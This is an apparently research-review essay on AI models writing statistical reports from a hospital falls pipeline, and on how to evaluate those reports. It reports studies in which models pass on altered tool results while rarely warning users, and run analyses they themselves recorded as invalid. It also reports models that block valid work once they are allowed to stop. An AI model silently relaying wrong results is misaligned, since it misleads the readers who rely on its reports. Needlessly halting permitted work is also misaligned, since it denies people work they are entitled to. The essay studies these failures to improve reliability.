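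The rate is the usual measure for this question. *Patient Fall Rate* (2011), from the National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures for US healthcare, defines the measure as falls per 1,000 patient-days. Healey (2011), in *Implementing a Fall Prevention Program*, points out that rates allow comparisons between hospitals of different sizes but can disguise the scale of the problem. Someone planning how many injuries the hospital will have to treat needs the count, so whether the pipeline computed the right number depends on who is reading.

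The higher rate doesn't show that ward A became more dangerous either. If falls are independent, these numbers are consistent with anything from about a 40% drop in the underlying risk to nearly a tripling.

The mix of patients may also have changed. Suppose that in both years frail patients fall six times per 1,000 patient-days and other patients fall once. If the ward had 2,000 frail patient-days and 3,000 others in 2024, then 1,800 and 1,200 in 2025, the expected rate would rise from 3.0 to 4.0 without any patient being at greater risk. *Preventing Fall-Related Injuries*, by the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, warns that fall rates cannot be meaningfully compared unless the data are adjusted for risk in the same way.

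A model given only the counts can't calculate the rate. But it may have learned that hospitals usually divide falls by patient-days, and it could then work out that ward A's rate dropped only if its patient-days dropped by less than 20%. That would alert the manager to the problem without inventing any data. To go further, the model would need the patient-days, the definition of a fall, a note that beds had closed, and the question the manager wanted answered. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which is about AI agents that analyse Earth-science data, recommends supplying this kind of expert context with the data, and notes that preparing it requires paying skilled people.

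The rules would also have to let the model mention the problem. A strict rule against adding content would keep patient-days out of the report if the record doesn't contain them, even if the model has identified them as important.

### Whether models notice wrong results

Permission is useful only if models notice that something is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) had six models carry out 24 tasks with software tools and made one tool fail in most runs. The models treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error and 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool worked normally, although the test environments sometimes produced real errors of their own. Asking the models in the prompt to check each result made no difference.

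Upstream errors mostly look like the plausible wrong values. The pipeline doesn't print an error message next to ward A's 12 falls.

A model may also notice a wrong result and still pass it on. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models arithmetic problems and altered the output of the code the models ran. The models could solve 85% of these problems without a tool, yet they gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of cases. In tests with code and web search, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning to the user. Two of the models mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in about 90% of the code cases where they gave the wrong number.

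When the researchers supplied the same wrong numbers to six of the models in different ways, the models adopted 40.2% of them from a tool, but only 1.8% from the user and 3.8% from background text. A model may therefore check the evidence record more carefully if developers put it in the prompt than if the model fetches it with a tool. This may not help with ward A's falls, however, because the models could redo the arithmetic in the study, but nobody can recalculate the ward's falls from a table that contains only the total.

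A model may record evidence that a method is wrong and still use it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on industrial quality control, where many analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, a measure of how well a machine meets its specification means little if the machine's output is unstable. The models continued correctly 92% of the time when the check succeeded, but stopped or changed course as they should have only 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 cases, a model correctly recorded that the check had failed, then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out.

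The 19% score is harsh because a model failed if it ran the invalid analysis at all, even if its report ignored the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the models acted on invalid evidence in 47% of these decisions, with a margin of error from 31% to 61%. That figure better reflects what would reach a reader, and it is still very high.

Telling the models they could stop helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy after failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. A hospital that let a model stop the analysis for its monthly report would catch more invalid analyses but lose some valid ones.

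### False assurances and false alarms

How closely a model examines a statement also depends on whether the statement is reassuring. Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in *Trusting the Tool* with 916 pairs of functions (short sections of a program). One function in each pair had a real security flaw, and the other was the same function after programmers had fixed the flaw. Eleven model configurations from four companies judged whether functions were safe, though most saw only some of the pairs.

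The models read the code together with notes from a static analyser. Some notes were true, and the researchers had made others false. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing. The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function, so the differences reflect whether the notes were true rather than whether the model had any notes.

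These are the results for the first four configurations:

| Model | Flaws found with true notes | Flaws found with false assurances | Fixed functions cleared with true notes | Fixed functions cleared with false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

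For four of the seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven models, and two of the models in the table did significantly better with them. This is probably because a model looks for the supposedly missing check, finds it, and becomes more confident that the function is safe. A false assurance that the check is there gives the model no reason to look for it.

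The models' answers fit this explanation. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could recognise false assurances almost as well as false alarms.

Liu and Gao then added this separate check. One call compared each note with the code and flagged contradictions for the model that judged the function. On 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat found 66% of the flaws despite false assurances, compared with 54% without the check, and it did no worse when the notes were true. qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, but that difference could be due to chance.

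Changing the prompt was less reliable. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's score from 64% to 82% in the first experiment, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

The separate check has its own serious weakness, since deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings. A hospital checker that behaved like this and could delete warnings might remove nearly half of the real ones.

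The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and real analysers make different mistakes. The models could also check the notes against the code, whereas a model that writes ward reports usually can't check whether the record is true. If it treats assurances as these models did, it will probably accept "all wards submitted complete data" without question, which makes that line riskier to put in the record than "ward B's December reports are missing". A plain count, such as 12 falls, may have the same effect because it doesn't show whether any falls are missing, but the experiment didn't test this. EVIDENT, the system for discarding false alarms about software, limits the danger by not letting a model make the final decision.

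### When a model ignores a corrected result

A model can also give too little weight to the results it receives. Suppose the manager corrects the clerk's slip, changing ward A's 2025 count in the record from 12 to 15. The model should now write that ward A had the same number of falls in both years, but it might still describe an improvement.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 openly available models follow such changes. In one of four tasks, a model graded a student's chemistry answer by marking each criterion on a list as true or false and then giving a total score, which the marks fully determined. The researchers then edited the marks, correcting lists that contained mistakes and adding mistakes to correct lists, and asked the model for the score again.

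A model could pass the first part of the test by giving an answer that matched its own intermediate result. To pass the whole test, it also had to give the answer that followed from the edited version. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did as follows:

| Task | Passed the first part | Passed both parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grading chemistry answers | 83% | 70% |
| Checking factual claims | 45% | 10% |
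| Checking statements about tables | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting the output of code | 74% | 16% |

Across the models, the average gap was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the tasks and smaller for tables.

The result for code has a fairly innocent explanation. A model that can work out a program's output directly doesn't need the step-by-step trace that the researchers edited. If the edit introduced a mistake, a model that ignored it was right about the program, even though it was unfaithful to the trace.

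However, the models followed edits that introduced mistakes more often than edits that corrected them, which is the opposite of what the ward manager needs. Some of this difference may come from the difficulty of the questions, because the researchers could only correct an intermediate result if the model had got it wrong.

When the model passed the edited marks to a program that added them up, the problem almost disappeared, with the gap falling below three points in most combinations of model and task. Stronger instructions gave mixed results. For one model, the strongest instructions raised the share that passed both parts from 52% to 63% in chemistry but lowered it from 31% to 21% for factual claims. The researchers turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode and didn't test the leading commercial models, which may follow corrections better.

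This is another reason for the hospital to have software compute the change and print the numbers after each correction. A model needs the incident reports to find mistakes in the record, but once it has them, it can reach its own answer and may ignore the record. The hospital can avoid this problem by giving the incident reports to one model and having another write from the record alone.

### A reviewer that can't change the results

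The first model would act as a reviewer, which may question the pipeline's results but can't alter them. The process could work like this:

1. The pipeline computes the evidence record.
2. The reviewer reads the record, the manager's question, the definitions, the incident reports and a list of recent changes on the wards.
3. It returns a list of doubts. Each doubt points to an entry in the record and names the information that would settle it.
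4. A person looks into the doubts. If the record is wrong, somebody corrects the data or the code and runs the pipeline again.
5. The second model writes the report from the record, and software prints any unresolved doubts under a separate heading.

For ward A, the reviewer might write, "The record includes the number of falls but not patient-days. Ten beds closed, so the fall rate may have risen even though the number of falls dropped. We would need patient-days for both years to tell."

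The main argument for this design is that the model can use its general knowledge without mixing guesses into the results. The manager can see which statements came from the pipeline and which are only questions. Somebody has to spend time checking a mistaken doubt, but a mistaken correction could put a false number in the report without anyone noticing.

Asking for doubts as a separate task also fits Liu and Gao's finding that deepseek-chat could reject most false assurances when checking them was its only job. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar benefit for agents whose tools return faulty data. When a second model checked their work against structured tool outputs, the agents recovered correctly more often and invented fewer answers. Their errors typically began when they accepted the faulty data, so it makes sense to review the record before anyone writes from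 it.

The reviewer shouldn't be able to stop the report or remove the pipeline's own warnings. GPT-6 Astra's results show that a model allowed to stop can block valid work. A reviewer that rejected 45% of true warnings would do more harm by deleting them than by adding a few unnecessary questions.

False doubts are the strongest argument against having a reviewer at all. Suppose 5 out of 100 reports contain an upstream error, and the reviewer questions 58.8% of those and 26.8% of the others, the rates Kraishan measured. It would question about 3 reports with errors and 25 without, so only about one in ten of its doubts would be justified. A busy manager would soon stop reading them. Those rates come from models doing other tasks, and a dedicated reviewer might do much better, but most of its doubts would be worth investigating only if upstream errors were common or it rarely questioned correct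 reports.

The reviewer would also miss two of the five faulty reports in this example, and the manager might take the lack of a warning as approval. It can't discover that beds closed if nobody records the closure. And if the same model helped write the pipeline's rules, it may well repeat its mistaken assumptions when reviewing.

I think a reviewer is worth having when a wrong report would do serious harm and somebody has time to investigate. It is probably most useful in the first few months, before anyone knows what the specification has left out. Once a reviewer has pointed out the missing patient-days, a programmer can make the pipeline print the rate beside every count, so the hospital no longer depends on a model to notice the omission.

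## How correctness would have to be measured

Testing whether a reviewer, a claim ledger or a freer model makes reports more correct requires deciding what counts as correct. Several of the experiments took that standard from the pipeline itself. *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, for example, scored the models' rankings against the code's.

### When the pipeline is the answer key

Suppose a hospital's software and a model each name the ward that most needs attention in 100 monthly reports. The software is right 80 times. The model corrects 15 of the software's 20 mistakes, repeats the other 5 and makes 5 new ones, so it is right 90 times. The result depends on the answer key:

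| Answer key | Software's errors | Model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 20% | 10% |
| The software's choices | 0% | 20% |

Fifteen of the model's 20 apparent errors are improvements on the software's choices, and they count as errors only because those choices serve as the answer key. No model could outscore the software on this measure, because the software always gets a perfect score against its own choices.

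Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, found a case like this. They invented students whose benefit from a course followed a known formula. A statistical program estimated each student's benefit from simulated outcomes, and the researchers trained a small language model to reproduce and explain the estimates. The program's estimates correlated with the true benefits at about 0.65, and the language model's at about 0.72. An evaluation that used the program as the answer key would have counted this improvement as error. The researchers ran only five simulations, and they think the procedure smoothed out random noise in the program's estimates, which is much less impressive than reasoning about the students.

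Pan and colleagues then used data about real students, whose true benefits nobody knows. They could report only that the model's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the program's. That correlation doesn't show which estimate was closer to the truth when the two disagreed.

Checking the text against the calculations behind it doesn't solve this problem. In the simulation, 99.8% of the model's explanations matched its own calculations, whether it had learned from the true benefits or from the program's noisy estimates. But when it learned from the noisy estimates, an average of 26% of the factors it cited had nothing to do with how much a student benefited, compared with none when it learned from the true benefits.

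A human-written report isn't a reliable standard for correctness either. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, points out that comparing a generated text with a human one makes no sense if the generated text may be better. Onderková adds that a table supports many valid findings, so a good report can differ completely from an expert's.

Even carefully compiled lists of findings have faults. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, found redundant findings, inconsistent formats and poorly conceived objectives in InsightBench, an earlier test of how well AI agents discover patterns in data. If a list contains the same finding twice, a model that misses it loses points for it twice.

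A fair comparison needs a source of truth that doesn't depend on the pipeline or the model. Nurses could check the fall counts by rereading the original incident reports without seeing what either system produced. The hospital could run a randomised trial to measure the effect of hourly rounds. In a simulation, the researchers know the truth because they wrote the rules that produced the data. Evaluators still have to rely on readers to judge importance.

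### Scoring one ward report

Suppose the evidence record contains the six fall counts, the hospital totals, ward A's falls per 1,000 patient-days and a test showing that chance could easily explain ward A's drop. A model writes this report:

"Falls in ward A dropped sharply in 2025, by 20% (from 15 to 12), because nurses began hourly rounds. Ward C also had fewer falls."

The report contains seven claims:

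- Ward A had 15 falls in 2024.
- Ward A had 12 falls in 2025.
- Ward A's falls dropped by 20%.
- The drop was sharp.
- Nurses began hourly rounds.
- The rounds explain the drop.
- Ward C had fewer falls than in 2024.

Suppose also that nurses really did begin hourly rounds, and that a clerk filed three of ward A's 2025 falls under ward B. Eight measures then give these results:

| Measure | What evaluators calculate | Ward report |
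| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims | Claims that the record doesn't support, out of all claims | 4 of 7 |
| Omissions | Required findings that are missing, out of all required findings | 2 of 2 |
| Selection | Usefulness of the chosen findings, out of the most possible for that number of findings | 4 of 10 points |
| Direction | Reversed directions, out of all directions stated | 1 of 2 |
| Strength | Claims that are too strong and claims that are too weak, counted separately | 1 too strong, 0 too weak |
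| Agreement across runs | Numbers that two reports share, out of all the numbers in either | 1 of 4 |
| Upstream validity | Entries in the record that are true, out of all entries checked | 4 of 6 counts |
| Readers' beliefs | Readers who come away with a false belief, out of all readers | 8 of 10 |

The four unsupported claims are "sharply", both claims about hourly rounds, and the claim about ward C. The measures of direction and strength also cover two of these because they need different fixes.

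The required findings were the hospital total and ward A's rate of falls, which the manager had asked for in every report. Evaluators need to decide which findings are required before they see any reports. Otherwise, they may conclude that whatever a good report left out wasn't necessary.

To measure selection, suppose several managers assigned points to each possible finding in advance: 5 for the hospital total, 5 for ward A's rate, 3 for ward B's rise, and 2 each for the changes in the other wards' counts. The report covers two findings worth 4 points in total, while the best two are worth 10. This score is rough because it values each finding separately, although ward A's count is more useful next to its rate than by itself. It also ignores whether the report describes the findings correctly, which the other measures cover.

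Upstream validity is low because the clerk's slip made two counts wrong. Ward A actually had 15 falls in 2025, and ward B had 10. Three of the seven claims are faithful to the record and two are true of the world. Only one claim, that ward A had 15 falls in 2024, is both.

The figure for readers' beliefs is invented, because nobody can calculate it from the text. Evaluators would have to ask managers, for example, "Did ward A's rate of falls go up or down?" By the correct count, the rate rose from 3 to 5 falls per 1,000 patient-days. If eight of ten managers answer "down" after reading the report, the report has probably misled them, but evaluators can confirm that only by comparing them with managers who didn't read it.

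Combining the eight results into one score would hide too much. A blank page contains no unsupported claims and no reversed directions, so it could outscore a useful report with one small mistake.

### Agreement across runs

The measure of agreement in the table is called Jaccard similarity. If A is the set of numbers in one report and B is the set in another, then:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The ward report contains the numbers 12, 15 and 20%. Suppose the model runs again on the same record and writes that ward A had 12 falls and that ward B's falls rose by 30%. The two reports share one number, 12, out of four distinct numbers (12, 15, 20% and 30%), so their agreement is 1/4.

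Two reports can both match the record and still have low agreement. For example, a report with ward A's counts {12, 15} and another with the hospital totals {38, 40} agree at 0. Reports can also agree perfectly and be wrong, as when software prints the clerk's wrong count every time. The formula also ignores what each number refers to, so two reports still agree at 1 if one swaps the other's counts for wards A and B.

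*Provenance Before Prose* uses this formula to compare claim-locked reporting with other methods, but treats numbers within 5% of each other as equal, so 39 falls and 40 falls would match. The paper states that high agreement means the content "is stable, not that it is correct". A hospital can still use the measure to detect a problem. If agreement is low for a report that should contain the same findings every time, something other than the data is changing what managers read.

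### What automatic scores miss

Evaluators can't read every report, so they often score reports with software. FActScore, a widely used method, splits a text into small facts and calculates the share that a source supports. *Provenance Before Prose* gives two examples of how badly such scoring can fail on statistical results.

In one drug trial, the correct result was a decrease. A model's report had the opposite result, but it reused numbers from the evidence and scored a perfect 1.00. In another trial, an outcome rose from 2.77 to 5.76. The claim-locked report was correct but scored 0.00, because it showed the increase with the two numbers rather than words that matched the evidence.

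These are two chosen examples, but the average scores for 30 trials are also strange:

| Method | FActScore | SelfCheckGPT | Reports with a reversed direction, according to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model writes freely | 0.835 | 0.831 | 14 of 120 |
| Hybrid template | 0.770 | 0.812 | 17 of 120 |
| Claim-locked reporting | 0.552 | 0.974 | 0 of 120 |

FActScore gave its lowest score to the only method without reversals. It also scored the hybrid template, which had the most reversals, below free writing, so its scores don't consistently rise with the number of reversals. Both low-scoring methods use software to print the results, so FActScore may be penalising their terse wording. SelfCheckGPT ranks claim-locked reporting first, but it measures only whether repeated outputs are consistent.

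FActScore can also miss texts that mislead by combining true facts. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) found that it tended to score truthful and deceptive texts about equally high, because it doesn't check how the facts fit together. The paper's own method did best, but on average it would rank a randomly chosen truthful text above a randomly chosen deceptive one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

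Models trained specifically to compare sentences with tables don't do well either. Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025), in *FreshTab*, had models write statements about recent Wikipedia tables and asked people to highlight the errors. They then compared those judgements with three automatic ones:

| Automatic measure | Correlation with human judgement |
| --- | --- |
| TAPEX, a model trained on tables | 0.11 |
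| TAPAS, a model trained on tables | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3, a general language model acting as a judge | 0.53 |

A correlation of 1 would be perfect. Squaring the correlations shows that TAPEX and TAPAS each account for only about 1% of the variation in the human judgements, while Llama accounts for 28%.

The weak measures were also misleading. Human annotators found fewer errors in the statements about new tables than in those about old tables on similar subjects. TAPEX scores, however, were mostly lower for the new tables, which suggested that models did worse on tables they couldn't have seen during training.

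But the models had partly avoided errors on new tables by making simpler statements. They wrote things like "France is in qualifying group D", which only requires copying, whereas they wrote things like "3 episodes have ratings above 16%" about old tables, which requires counting. Evaluators who compare error rates should therefore also record what kinds of claims each system makes.

### Models as judges

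A language model can also compare two reports and choose the better one. Gupta tried this with explanations of credit card recommendations. In each of 150 pairs, one text contained the claims that had passed VERITYGATE's checks, and the other was an unchecked explanation that a model had written from a brief summary. GPT-4o compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

It chose whichever text came first in 83% of the 300 comparisons, and reversing the order changed its choice in 66% of the pairs. In the other 34%, it chose the same text in both orders, so its choice came first exactly half the time, which accounts for 17 of the 83 percentage points. The remaining 66 points imply that it chose the first text both times in practically all of the pairs where its choice changed.

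When the judge was consistent, it strongly preferred the unchecked text. It couldn't assess which text was more faithful, because it didn't have the evidence. Its preference may also have been reasonable, because software had deleted the failing claims from the checked texts, which may have made them read badly. So the experiment shows that evaluators should swap the order of the texts and give the judge the evidence, but it doesn't show that a judge with the evidence would make the same mistake.

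Newer judges with access to the data are much better at some tasks. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark errors in texts about weather, phones, ice hockey and other subjects. The correlation between the two judges depended on what they were judging:

| What the judges compared | Correlation |
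| --- | --- |
| Average number of errors for each system | 0.955 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.666 |
| Which words contained an incorrect fact | 0.618 |
| Which words were misleading | 0.169 |

The judges agreed most about whole systems because averaging partly cancels out their differences on individual texts. GPT-5.1's ranking of the systems also closely matched people's. A developer can therefore use such a judge to choose between two systems, but should be much more careful about using it to decide whether this month's ward report is safe to send.

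The judges' counts of misleading passages differed widely. In 48 weather texts, GPT-5.1 marked 7 and Gemini marked 57. Three researchers with experience in the field also agreed about misleading passages hardly more than would be expected by chance, though they agreed well about which systems stated more incorrect facts. This is a good reason to test what readers come to believe. Evaluators can show managers the sentence "Falls in ward A dropped by 20%" and ask whether they think the ward has become safer, instead of asking an annotator whether the sentence could mislead someone.

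Song and colleagues told their judges not to count omissions as errors. They measured separately how much of the data each text covered.

### Marking the words that are wrong

Song and colleagues used span annotation, in which an annotator marks the exact words that contain an error and gives the error a category, such as "contradicts the data" or "misleading". A developer can learn more from these marks than from a score of 7 out of 10, because they show what to fix.

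In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared models with paid online workers who had passed a qualifying test. They examined a sample of annotations from each group and judged 49.5% of the models' and 45.3% of the workers' to be correct. Some of the others, including 17 of the 108 human annotations, identified a real problem but gave it the wrong category.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because half of the model annotations sampled came from a harder task, finding propaganda in news articles, while all the human annotations were of texts written from data. The samples also included the same number of model annotations from each category, so rare kinds of error counted as much as common ones. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often an annotation is correct in ordinary use. They also don't show how many errors the annotators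 missed.

Still, the result casts doubt on treating human annotations as the truth. If about half of the workers' marks are wrong, a model that disagrees with them may be right. Even the model annotations that the researchers considered correct had only a 24% overlap with the human ones, measured by marked characters with matching categories.

Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with the workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. Kasner and colleagues recommend writing detailed guidelines and checking the model's annotations against a sample that experts have marked. They also warn that the method isn't suited to finding omissions, since an annotator can't highlight words that aren't there. In the ward report, a model could mark "sharply", but evaluators would still need the list of required findings to notice the missing total.

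Reiter reaches similar conclusions about the field as a whole in a 2026 review. Model judges work well for some purposes and badly for others, and many researchers use them without checking which applies. Reiter recommends having knowledgeable people annotate specific problems, partly because online workers may secretly use a language model to do the task. Reiter also calls for more studies of what happens when people use a system in the real world. In research cited in the review, models answered health questions well when they received a full description of the case or talked to a simulated user, but much worse when they talked to real people, who often explained their problems confusingly.

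### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of the studies so far compares the main designs on data with a known truth and then measures what readers do. Such an experiment would need to vary three choices independently: whether software or a model selects the findings, computes the results and writes the text. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 designs:

| Selects | Computes | Writes | What the design resembles |
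| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Software | Software | An ordinary template |
| Software | Software | Model | A model that only narrates |
| Software | Model | Software | A template with numbers from a model's code |
| Software | Model | Model | A fixed list of questions that a model answers |
| Model | Software | Software | The hybrid template |
| Model | Software | Model | A model that chooses from finished results |
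| Model | Model | Software | An AI analyst that fills in a template |
| Model | Model | Model | An AI analyst that writes its own report |

When a model computes, it should write code and run it, because the sleep reports are already reason enough not to rely on unaided arithmetic. All eight designs are needed because one choice may change the effect of another. For example, letting a model select findings may achieve little if it can choose only from results the pipeline has already computed.

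The experiment could work like this:

1. One team simulates several hundred hospitals. For each ward, it sets the true risk of a fall, the mix of patients, the staffing and the effect of any change in care. The simulation then produces incident reports and tables from these settings.
2. The same team plants upstream errors in some hospitals, such as misfiled falls or a rule that nobody updated after beds closed. In others, it plants findings that an ordinary pipeline wouldn't look for, such as extra falls on nights when a ward was short of staff. Some hospitals get both and some get neither.
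3. A second team writes the pipeline and a third writes the prompts. Both know what the manager needs, but neither knows what the first team planted. They have equal time and can practise on the same example hospitals.
4. Each design produces several reports on each hospital from the same files.
5. Software checks the claims it can against the simulation's settings. Experts who don't know which design wrote a report judge the rest.
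6. Ward managers read the reports, answer questions about the wards and make a decision, such as which ward should get an extra night nurse.

Separate teams are important because a team that knows about the planted staffing problem could write a rule for it, and the experiment would no longer test findings that no rule covers. Separate teams also keep the pipeline's developers from writing the prompts it is compared with, which they did for the sleep reports.

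With the simulation, researchers can score the managers' decisions by their consequences. Suppose an extra nurse would prevent four falls a year in ward B but only one in ward A. If a manager reads a report and chooses ward A, the hospital will have three more falls a year than if the manager had chosen ward B. Each manager should read reports from all eight designs but see each hospital only once. Some managers should get only the tables, to show whether the reports help at all.

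An average score for decisions isn't enough. In one version of Pan and colleagues' simulation, the course benefited 97.1% of students. The small model trained on noisy estimates made the right recommendation for 97.1% of them, which is no better than recommending the course to everybody. It also recommended the course to every student whom it would clearly harm. The researchers caught this because they calculated a separate rate:

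harmful recommendations / all cases in which the recommendation would do harm

That rate was 100%. The ward experiment should likewise report how often managers left a dangerous ward without help, along with their average score.

The results would also have to be reported separately for each kind of hospital, because the researchers choose how many problems to plant. Suppose letting the model select findings prevents 10 bad decisions per 100 reports when there is a finding that no rule covers, but causes 1 per 100 otherwise. If p is the share of reports with such a finding, the model prevents more bad decisions than it causes when 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11, about 9%. The experiment can measure both rates, but each hospital would have to estimate p from its own history.

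Patterns in simulated data may be cleaner than those in real data. Models can also score well on a test for the wrong reasons. Reiter's review mentions research in which models got very high scores without the input data by using subtle clues in the questions. The researchers could test for this by removing the planted patterns from some files and checking whether the models still report those patterns. They should also repeat the experiment with old records from a real hospital, after nurses have checked the counts against the original incident reports. They couldn't learn the true effect of every decision from those records, but they could see whether the designs rank, on claims that people can check, in the same order as they did with simulated data.

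### How many claims to check

A system that makes no errors in a small test may still make many in use. A system with error rate p gets n independent claims all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If evaluators check 300 claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors.

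Errors can cluster within reports, though, so 30 reports with ten claims each may be only as informative as 30 independent claims, which raises the limit to about 10%. Choosing one claim at random from each of 300 reports on different hospitals is safer. The reports in which claim-locked reporting reversed no directions covered only 30 trials, so its true rate of reversals could still be close to 10%.

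Evaluators need a sample of this size for each kind of error that matters. Finding three hundred numbers correct doesn't show how often causal claims are wrong. A few hundred ordinary reports may also contain very few upstream errors, so evaluators may need to plant some.

An experiment comparing designs would need about 290 decisions on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% good decisions. A model selects the findings in four of the eight designs and software does in the other four, so 580 decisions in total would be enough to test that choice. The same decisions could also test the choices about computing and writing. Testing whether one of these choices changes the effect of another would take about four times as many decisions for a difference of the same size, and even more if decisions by the same manager tend to be alike.
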